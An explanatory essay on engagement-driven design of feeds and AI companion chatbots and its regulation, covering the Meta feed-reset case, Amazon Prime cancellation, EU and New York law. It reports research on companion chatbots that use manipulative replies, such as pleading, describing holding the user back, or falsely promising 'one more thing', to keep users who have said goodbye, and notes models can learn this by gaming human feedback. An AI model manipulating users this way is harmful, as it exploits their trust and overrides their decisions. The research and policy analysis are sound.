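Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that is not based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will respond to. Article 27(3) requires that users can reach this choice directly and easily from where the feed appears, and Article 25 prohibits dark patterns.

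Neither the platforms nor the European Commission appears to have published figures on how many Europeans use the option. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for outside experts to find out, among other things, how often people switch. The closest figure is from the X experiment, where 24% of the American users had been using the chronological feed. People do say they want less profiling. *Fix our feed*, in The Brussels Times, reports on a poll released with a campaign on the subject, in which support for turning profiling off by default was highest in Ireland, at 77%.

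Low use of a feed without profiling is hard to interpret, because platforms can make that choice difficult to keep. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this in 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but they put users back on the profiled one whenever they closed the app or moved to another section. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year. If she stopped switching, Meta would have recorded her spending most of her time in the profiled feed.

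The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025, holding that moving around an app is not a decision to return to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. It ordered Meta to make the choice last, and to make it easy to reach wherever it was not already, or face penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covers only users in the Netherlands (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

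Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the ruling on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Its judgment covers less of the law than it might have, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the Digital Services Act. Meta still disputes that finding and has said it will contest it in separate proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was pending in late August. At that time, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with every order.

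Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions. The appeal judges did not consider this complaint because the group had not attached a claim to it. A platform can therefore still make the alternative less attractive in ways that no court has examined, and then point to the few people who choose it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, similarly accuses YouTube of making its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to find.

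Fabbri asks whether people will use the control once they have it. Dutch users now have a lasting choice of feed, while users elsewhere in the EU may not. If Meta released the figures for both groups, comparing them would show how much of the apparent preference for profiled feeds came from users' choices being reset.

### What carries over to chatbots

A long conversation with a companion chatbot may mean that the user is enjoying it or that she cannot stop, and a company that counts messages will record both the same way. Training on users' approval adds to this measurement problem.

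No one knows whether people overuse chatbots to the same degree. Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles the split between impulse and reflection. But a feed can start the next video by itself, while a chatbot usually waits for the user to type, which gives her more chances to reflect on whether to continue. An experiment like the one by Allcott and colleagues, in which users of companion chatbots set their own limits, would measure how much of their use they would rather do without, but none seems to exist yet.

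Chatbots may be more dangerous than feeds for the reflective self. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that self knows what the content is worth, which is why the user eventually quits. In one case in the table, each visit would leave her 9 points worse off, so she stays away. If a companion persuades her that each exchange is worth 3 instead of 2, she will expect to gain 1 point per visit and go back. A feed can also mislead her about its value through its choice of other people's posts, but a companion can talk to her about the value of its company and answer her doubts as she raises them.

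The collective trap applies least to AI companions. Deleting one doesn't exclude a user from social events, so she loses roughly the same by leaving whether or not others stay. The trap could apply more to assistants used for study or work. A student who would prefer that nobody used AI for essays may use it because her classmates do and she is graded against them. This is a guess, since Bursztyn and colleagues did not study chatbots, but their method would suit the question well.

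A chatbot's influence may also outlast its use, but in a different way from X's. On X, the accounts people had followed kept supplying similar posts. Someone who stops talking to a chatbot has no such supply, and in the experiments on political persuasion, most of the effect of a single chat faded within months. But if someone has lost touch with her friends during a year with a companion chatbot, deleting the app will not restore those friendships.

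The feed-choice duty is the hardest to apply to chatbots. A feed can show the newest posts first, but a chatbot has no such obvious alternative, so somebody has to decide how warm, agreeable or persistent its plain version should be. The Dutch ruling on resets is easier to apply. If a user tells her companion chatbot to let her go when she says goodbye, it should still follow that instruction the next evening.

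## What happens when users try to leave

A user who has decided to leave may still stay. Leaving can take effort, which designers call friction, for instance when the company has hidden the cancel page. The company can also plead with her to stay or promise her something interesting as she leaves. Regulators can reduce friction by limiting the number of steps, but these appeals can work even when leaving takes a single click.

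A little friction can keep people from leaving for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman with the companion app would be 10 points better off every evening without it, but the trouble of cancelling would set her back 60 points once. She should cancel, because she would recover the 60 points within a week. But each evening she can avoid the trouble by putting it off, and she loses only 10 points by doing so. If she does this for a year, she loses 3,650 points. Her judgement of the app was right all along, so better information about it would not have helped her.

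### Friction

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much making a service harder to decline changes whether people accept it. They told a representative sample of American consumers that a company had automatically enrolled them in an identity theft protection plan, then varied what people had to do to decline it.

The control group could accept or decline with one click. The mild group saw an "accept" button marked as recommended next to a vaguer one for other options, and to decline they had to choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive group also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft before they could continue.

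In the control group, 11.3% of people kept the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. If about 11% of people really wanted such a plan, the obstacles account for more than half of the people who kept it in the mild group and nearly three quarters in the aggressive group. People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild obstacles. Only the aggressive obstacles provoked a strong backlash, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to prefer mild ones.

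These designs combined extra steps with loaded wording, so the extra steps alone did not produce the whole difference. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately in a second experiment, and obstruction was among the most effective, along with hidden information and trick questions. People were also declining a plan they had never asked for, whereas someone cancelling a service after a year of use may be more determined, or may have more to lose.

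Knowing about friction does little to remove it, because customers who recognise the obstacles still have to get past them. In introducing later work by Strahilevitz and the computer scientist Marshini Chetty, UChicago Computer Science similarly concludes that knowledge isn't enough to beat dark patterns.

### Amazon Prime and click-to-cancel

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The suit accused Amazon of duping millions of people into joining and making it onerous to cancel, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). Amazon reportedly called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Customers had to go through several screens, turn down special offers and repeatedly confirm their decision, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. A special offer may give a customer a good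 reason to stay, but repeated requests for confirmation do not.

The case went to trial in September 2025, but Amazon settled on the fourth day, so the jury never decided whether the cancellation process was illegal. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to simplify cancellation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that two executives must also comply with the order for three years. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and its spokesman told PBS that the company works hard to make it simple to sign up or cancel.

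Amazon's payment was one of the largest in the FTC's history, but it equals only about 33 hours of the company's sales, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Sales are not profit, but the share price also hardly moved. The order to simplify cancellation may help customers more than the penalty does.

Automatic refunds went to people who had joined through certain offers and then used few of the benefits. The settlement thus treated low use as a sign that someone had not wanted the membership. That makes sense for free delivery but would work badly for companion apps, where the people who find it hardest to leave may also be the heaviest users.

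The FTC had meanwhile tried to write a general rule. Its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule covered services that keep charging customers until they cancel, and aimed to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* explains. The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses.

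In March 2026 the FTC started the rulemaking again. According to Regulatory Oversight (2026), its notice contained no draft rule and asked whether a new one was necessary. Comments were due by 13 April. The agency can still sue under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear consent and a simple way to cancel, and which was one of the laws it used against Amazon. About 30 states have their own automatic renewal laws, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) considers some of them stricter than the federal rule that the court threw out.

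New York City has adopted its own version. Since 1 October 2026, companies there have had to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). Bhat (2026) describes it as the first such rule by a city in *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions*.

A rule like this would help someone who wants to stop paying for a companion app. It would do less for a user who only wants to end a conversation, because she isn't trying to cancel a subscription and can already close the app.

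### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations from three services for 60 common goodbye expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of some of the longest. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to let the company know they are about to leave.

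The researchers then audited the replies of six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so a companion app can evidently respond without manipulation when users try to leave. One app is too few to show that the company's social purpose made the difference.

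The researchers' definition of manipulation is broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. But even without the replies that used this tactic, about a quarter of the 1,000 replies would still count as manipulative, including pleas not to abandon the chatbot and descriptions of it physically holding the user back.

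The role-play setting may also have affected the rate. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a user who picks a possessive vampire may want him to grab her arm. Because GPT-4o stood in for real users, the audit could not distinguish unwelcome pressure from role-play that a real user would have enjoyed. However, each chatbot began pleading after only four exchanges, before it could have learned what the user liked.

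### An experiment with the exit in view

To test whether these replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then chose one of three goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now", and received one of six replies at random. Five were manipulative replies from the audit, and the sixth wished them a calm and peaceful day. A prominent "End Conversation" button appeared with the reply. Participants could click it and confirm their choice, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

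The table gives the averages after each reply. Its last column comes from a later experiment with different participants, who rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
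| Physically holds the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggests it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads not to be abandoned | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. In another 3% of manipulative replies, the chatbot ignored the user's goodbye and continued the conversation. The experiment did not test this tactic.

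All five manipulative replies led people to write more and stay longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was the hint, worded as "one more thing", which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and the average time from 16 to 98 seconds. Everyone could see the exit and knew that Jessie was an AI.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply kept people chatting. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short retorts such as "You can't stop me". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. A company that took the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction would therefore be wrong about many of these people.

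But when De Freitas and colleagues repeated the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people, curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time, whereas the line had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. Participants answered the questions after they had finished chatting, so some may have inferred from having stayed that they had been curious.

Politeness probably contributed too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, 50 for each manipulative reply. About 43% of the participants answered courteously. One reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough", and another offered to talk again after eight in the evening when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. People use the same manners to leave a conversation without hurting someone's feelings, although chatbots have no feelings as far as anyone knows.

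In the same sample, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Most of those who kept writing after the appeal had therefore not changed their minds, though they took longer to leave. The sample excluded everyone who left at once, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of all users stay against their will.

The "one more thing" message worked differently. Everyone in the sample who received it showed curiosity, often by asking what the thing was. Wanting to hear the rest was a sensible reason to stay for a moment, but the reason was false, because the researchers had written the line in advance and sent it whether or not Jessie had anything to add.

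### How serious the delays are

The longest average delay was under two minutes, and a user who logs off 82 seconds late loses little. If that happened every evening, she would lose about eight hours a year. But she might learn to ignore the line after a week, or the extra minute might give the companion time to start a subject that keeps her much longer. The experiment could not have shown either outcome, because it covered only one goodbye and stopped everyone after ten minutes.

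The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so the effect might be smaller on people who leave because they are tired or have somewhere to be. Participants had also only just met Jessie. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but the replication could not test that. It found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, and neither is long enough for someone to become deeply attached.

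The findings most strongly support a narrower claim, that an informed adult who can see how to leave and has decided to do so will often stay longer because of one sentence. If one sentence from a companion they barely know can do that, we can't safely assume that a close button is enough to protect people from a companion they care about.

### Which tactics drive users away

Companies that pressure departing users to stay may drive them away later. In the last experiment, 1,137 American adults imagined using an app by a fictional company, Companiona, and read one exchange in which the user said goodbye. Physical restraint raised their intention to quit from 46 points to 74, pleading raised it to 70, and pressing for an answer raised it to 60. All three tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app.

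Two of the tactics, suggesting that it was too soon to leave and hinting at "one more thing", did not significantly increase people's intention to quit or to warn others. People did think the company somewhat more liable for harm when it used the first tactic. The second did not significantly increase perceived liability or the view that users should be able to sue. People still rated both tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

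The neutral reply in this experiment, "Okay. That's all for now", was rather curt and may have put some people off, which would have hidden any small negative effect of the milder tactics. People were also judging a single message from an app they had never used, and the same tactic might annoy them if they met it every evening for a month. Those who said they intended to quit might also not have done so.

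If the pattern holds among real customers, the risk of losing them will deter companies only from their clumsiest tactics. A company that tried all five replies and kept whichever lengthened conversations without driving people away would choose the "one more thing" reply, which produced the longest delay in the experiment and the lowest intention to quit.

The apps in the audit had apparently not done this, since they pleaded with users more often than they hinted at something to come. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from training or from the way the characters were written. If companies start to optimise the replies, regulators should expect fewer pleas and more cliffhangers. China's ban on obstructing users who ask to leave could apply to both, though a cliffhanger looks much less like obstruction.

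### Designs that discourage leaving

Most conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' data contained no goodbye, so a company that wants to prolong them has to act earlier. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) describe several ways to do this in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology. They collected hundreds of dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots. They looked for examples in existing products but did not measure how common each pattern is, and some of the 37 are still hypothetical.

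Social media feeds keep people scrolling by never ending. Joshi and colleagues see a counterpart in chatbots that finish their answers with another question, a suggested next step or a teaser. In one example, ChatGPT ended a reply by mentioning something it had not yet explained and adding, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". This is the "one more thing" tactic used before the user says goodbye. Follow-up questions are often useful, and someone planning a kitchen may be glad to be asked about its size. A better sign of a dark pattern is withholding something the chatbot could have included in its answer.

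A tool meant to help people stop can also encourage them to continue. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is plain text reading "This was helpful". A tired user who taps the prominent button will keep chatting. The break reminders that California requires for minors could have a similar design, and a company using it could still truthfully report that it had reminded everyone.

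Other designs make users lose something if they stay away or remove their data. Replika rewards people who log in on consecutive days, so a user who skips a day loses her streak. Google keeps some information about a person's use of its services, which include the Gemini chatbot, until she deletes her whole Google account. For many people, deleting a chatbot's records would then mean losing their email too.

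Joshi and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it, because a model can produce manipulative replies that no designer wrote. This is reasonable from the user's side, since the effect is the same either way. Ignoring intent makes blame harder to assign, but the researchers note that the patterns differ between platforms, so companies must have some control over them.

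### What a user loses by leaving

Economists use the term "switching costs" for what a customer loses by changing supplier. Someone who changes banks may have to move her standing orders, which is tedious, but she ends up with an equivalent account. A user who leaves a companion chatbot may lose things that no other supplier can replace, even if cancelling takes one click and the chatbot sends a friendly goodbye.

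Stored memory can make it harder to leave. After a year, a companion may have stored details of the user's job, her quarrel with her sister and the jokes they share, all of which a new companion would lack. Ordinary assistants can create the same problem. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who wanted only to change a privacy setting, not to leave ChatGPT. When he turned off the data consent option, the system deleted his whole history, and he lost two years of work.

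Attachment is harder to measure, but users' reactions to product changes give some idea of its strength. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind an earlier version of ChatGPT, some users who had become attached to its warmer tone were badly distressed. One called the retirement "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

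In both cases the company took away something users wanted to keep, so these cases are only indirect evidence about people who choose to leave. A loss may hurt more when someone else imposes it, and the people who protest in public are probably the most attached. But these users still had the same app, and OpenAI's users also had newer models to talk to. If those were no substitute, a rival's app is unlikely to have been one either, and moving to another service gives such users little protection.

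Joshi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by threatening to delete memories, or a beloved persona, unless the user pays. They had not found a chatbot that did so. In August 2025, OpenAI came close to this when it withdrew GPT-4o and, after protests, restored it within days for paying subscribers. Nothing suggests that it withdrew the model to sell subscriptions, but users attached to the model had to pay to get it back. The episode also supports Hirschman's view that complaining can work where leaving does not.

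*Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 evaluation of five popular companion apps, found that the businesses behind them take minimal responsibility and offer few guarantees in their terms. Users who depend on one company for a companion, and would find it painful to leave, may therefore have no assurance that it will still be available next month.

Attachment is not a fault in itself. It also makes people slow to abandon their friends, and a user who stays because she would miss her companion may be weighing a real loss correctly. But that loss grows while she is finding out how the app affects her. In the first week she could leave easily, but she cannot yet know whether the app will crowd out her friends. After a year she may know very well, and by then leaving would feel something like a bereavement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' sadness at the end of conversations was already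 growing within a month.

Letting users take their chat records with them, as China requires, reduces the problem of lost memories but does little about attachment. It could also help the next companion keep them. If the woman gives her records to a rival companion, it will have information from the first evening about which of her friends she has doubts about and what has made her stay before. Its maker may also earn more when she stays.

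## Protections that do not rely on the user's judgement

Lawmakers can also restrict how AI influences users. A ban on chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye protects people who don't notice the tactic, as well as those who recognise it but stay anyway. The EU already bans AI manipulation that causes significant harm, and from January 2027 New York will restrict twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour for minors. Adults get less protection of this kind. The EU's newest proposal would ban some manipulative designs for everyone, but its main remedy for compulsive use is an off switch, which helps adults only if they decide to use it.

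### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits marketing or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
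2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion's "one more thing" reply to a goodbye is deceptive if the companion has nothing to add. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, this reply delayed people who had just said they were leaving. A regulator could argue that it meets the first three conditions, but the case would fail on the fourth because logging off 82 seconds late does nobody significant harm.

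The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cover physical, psychological and financial harm. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether effects build up over time. The harm might therefore include a user gradually losing her friends because of an app. An authority would still have to show that manipulation caused the loss, and the company holds most of the records.

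Because of the harm threshold, the ban does not cover ordinary salesmanship. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, also excludes common commercial practices that are otherwise lawful. But the threshold also leaves out tactics that harm each person only slightly. If a million users each lost eight hours a year, the total would equal a year's work for about 4,000 people. Article 5 mentions harm to a group of persons, but it is unclear whether a court would add up losses this small.

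According to the guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", because a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. A company whose chatbot learned to plead during training is therefore not automatically exempt. This fits the second condition, which covers effects as well as aims.

Article 5 has no exception for companies that inform their users, and recital 29 covers people who are aware of a technique but "are not able to control or resist" it. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law but not to extend it, and this recital does not match the article exactly. A woman who knows she should log off, but stays because her AI companion begged her to, has made an informed decision and failed to act on it. The company could argue that Article 5 does not apply because it never impaired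 her ability to decide. Still, the recital is good evidence that lawmakers meant to protect her too.

A company's disclosures can still affect whether its technique counts as manipulative. The guidelines treat persuasion as lawful when a system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. Labelling the system as AI does little on its own to meet these conditions.

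### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed broader rules on 11 November 2026 in the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which predates the attention economy, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

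Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it does not require significant harm. It would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns covers only online platforms and so may miss an app in which people talk only to a chatbot. An annex would list ten practices that are always unfair. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that these include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A companion chatbot that argues whenever a user says goodbye does much the same thing. Whether the ban covers it may depend on whether a chatbot's sentences count as part of its interface.

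Article 3(3) could matter more for chatbots. The test in EU consumer law is generally whether a practice is likely to make people take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying something. The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service also counts. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as codifying how the existing directive is already interpreted. A false promise that keeps a user talking could then be an unfair practice even if she spends nothing.

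The proposal would also broaden the definition of vulnerability to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not.

Article 17 would require services to let users disable features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among the features the article covers. It therefore applies to chatbots, and people who use a companion chatbot might be able to keep it while switching off its attempts to prolong the conversation. Article 29 would ban designs that undermine these duties, which should rule out the kind of resets that Bits of Freedom took Meta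 to court over.

The switch still depends on the user's judgement. Someone whose companion has convinced her that another hour is well spent has no reason to look for it, so the people with the largest induced bias are the least likely to benefit. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer commissioner, presented the proposal as giving people "more choice and control", but these are of little use to people who do not see a problem.

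According to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, the Commission considered having such features switched off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. This figure is weak evidence about the general public because it excludes everyone who opposed action or didn't respond.

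Some of the Digital Fairness Act's rules for minors would not depend on the user's choice. Companies could not sell loot boxes, which are paid bundles with unknown contents, to anyone under 18, while adults would only get the option to disable them. Virtual currencies in games would be off by default for minors, and only a parent could approve them. Traders could not show advertising based on profiling to anyone they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

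Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* partly supports them, arguing that the 2005 directive should already prohibit interfaces that exploit data and behavioural traits to make people stay longer. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that these practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. A specific list of banned practices is easier to enforce.

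### New York's restrictions for minors

New York had been one of only two states whose companion laws gave minors no extra protection. In June 2026, the state Assembly unanimously passed a bill to change this, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to Popular AI's *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026). The law, S9051B (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features".

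| Subject | Restricted chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot is | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Its relationship with the user | Implying a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; other deceptive or companionship-simulating features that the attorney general identifies |
| How it influences the user | Personal opinions and emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions; using personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago; putting engagement above safety guardrails |
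| Dangerous content | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; sexual content |

Several of these restrictions deal with influence that a label cannot correct. An AI companion would not be allowed to tell a fourteen-year-old "Please don't leave", because that is an emotional appeal. Nor could it agree just to please her that her friends are hopeless, or encourage her to stop seeing them.

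The "one more thing" reply might still be allowed, because it need not flatter, claim a relationship or appeal to emotion, and the clause on engagement applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general could issue a regulation to cover such replies, since a false promise of something more to say is deceptive.

Other restrictions could do harm. The clause on old information stops a chatbot from exploiting what a lonely teenager confided last week, but if read literally, it would also stop the chatbot from responding more carefully to a teenager who mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before.

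The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. A customer service bot or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Operators must withhold the restricted features from every user until they have checked that the user is not a minor, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and make operators give up their profits from it.

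Nobody can yet measure what the law achieves. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people only slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. This suggests that removing flattery would have modest benefits, but the trial was short and the participants were adults.

### Defaults, advance limits and waiting periods

A safe default protects people who do nothing. Suppose a companion app has a setting for messages that urge users to stay, and only 10% of users ever change a setting. If the messages are on by default, 10% of users will be free of them, compared with 90% if they are off by default. These numbers are invented, but defaults can have very large effects. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically.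 Of those employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of earlier recruits, who had to sign up themselves.

Defaults protect a user even if she doesn't notice a tactic or work out how it harms her. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes that features rewarding time or money spent should be off by default, with users free to turn them on. European guidance on minors, summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, calls for platforms to disable streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default, and to put safeguards around built-in chatbots. With such defaults, some people will never find a feature they would have enjoyed. Companies also have a reason to nag users into switching everything back on, so defaults need an accompanying rule against nagging.

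Limits set in advance still rely on the user's judgement, but she uses it when nobody is pleading with her to stay. The woman with the companion app could decide at breakfast that it should close at eleven that night. Such limits mainly help with the last step, leaving. The best evidence comes from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which limits that were hard to override reduced use by 16%.

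A limit that a user sets on her own use works less well if the app has already influenced her before she chooses it. Asking her at sign-up avoids this, but she then knows very little about how she will use the app. An operator could ask at both points and apply the stricter limit until she has had a day to reconsider. Strict limits can also cut people off during a crisis, so an app would have to keep crisis help available after the limit takes effect.

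Cooling-off periods give people time to undo a commitment. EU law already allows consumers to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. A cooling-off period can repair a failure of judgement because influence often fades. Suppose an enthusiastic chatbot raises a user's estimate of an annual subscription's value from 40 to 55, when her best alternative is worth 50. She subscribes. If the bias fades to 40% of its original size, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after a political chat, her estimate falls to 46 and she will want to cancel, but 14 days might be too short for the bias to fade that far.

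The calculation also holds only if she stops talking to the chatbot in the meantime, since daily conversations could renew the bias. Waiting periods should apply to commitments such as buying a year's subscription, where a week's delay protects the user, and not to cancelling, where it makes leaving harder. The main drawback is that people who were sure from the start have to wait for something they want.

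### Duties of loyalty and audits

Some reformers want technology companies to have a duty to put users' interests first, similar to the duty a lawyer or trustee has to a client. The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) comes close by proposing to ban designs that subject users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. Such a duty would fix the steps of noticing and judging by removing the provider's reason to mislead users. A companion designed under this duty would let the woman leave when she wants to, even if that made the session shorter.

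There is some evidence that loyalty duties work in finance. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), used differences between US states to study sales of annuities, a kind of retirement product. They found that a duty to act in the client's interest raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But nobody can calculate the value of an evening with an AI companion the way a researcher can calculate an annuity's return, so a court would have to decide what the user's interests were. Companies might respond by making their products blander than users want.

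Audits could supply some of the missing evidence. Salvi and colleagues let people in the bookshop experiment reconsider their choices after learning about the steering. An auditor could do the same with people who have just renewed a companion subscription.

The auditor would need a comparison group, because some people change their minds just because they are asked again. Suppose the auditor randomly divides 2,000 subscribers into two equal groups and offers everyone a full refund. One group first reads an account of how the app was trained, what it was rewarded for and which tactics it used on them. If 90% of the uninformed group and 78% of the informed group keep their subscriptions, the information changed the decisions of about 12 in 100 people, with a margin of error of about 3. A regulator could order a company to drop its tactics if the gap exceeded a set limit.

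An audit of this kind would repair the judging step for all users, including those who never read a notice, because a sample of well-informed users would in effect decide for the rest. But an account that describes the app as a manipulation machine could frighten people out of a subscription they value, so someone independent would have to write it. The audit would also miss users whose preferences have changed so thoroughly that the facts no longer bother them, like Bob and his conspiracy theories. It would cost the company money to pay refunds and open its records. No regulator appears to have run such an audit on a chatbot.

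### Objections

Any rule that overrides people's choices can be called paternalistic, but the criticism applies more to some rules than to others. If a law forces the app to close at eleven, the woman loses an evening she may have wanted. If it only forbids the app from begging her to stay, she can still talk until morning. She may enjoy the begging, so turning it off by default is better than banning it, because she can switch it back on. For adults, this is a good reason to prefer defaults when a tactic is merely annoying or wasteful, and to keep bans for serious harm and deception.

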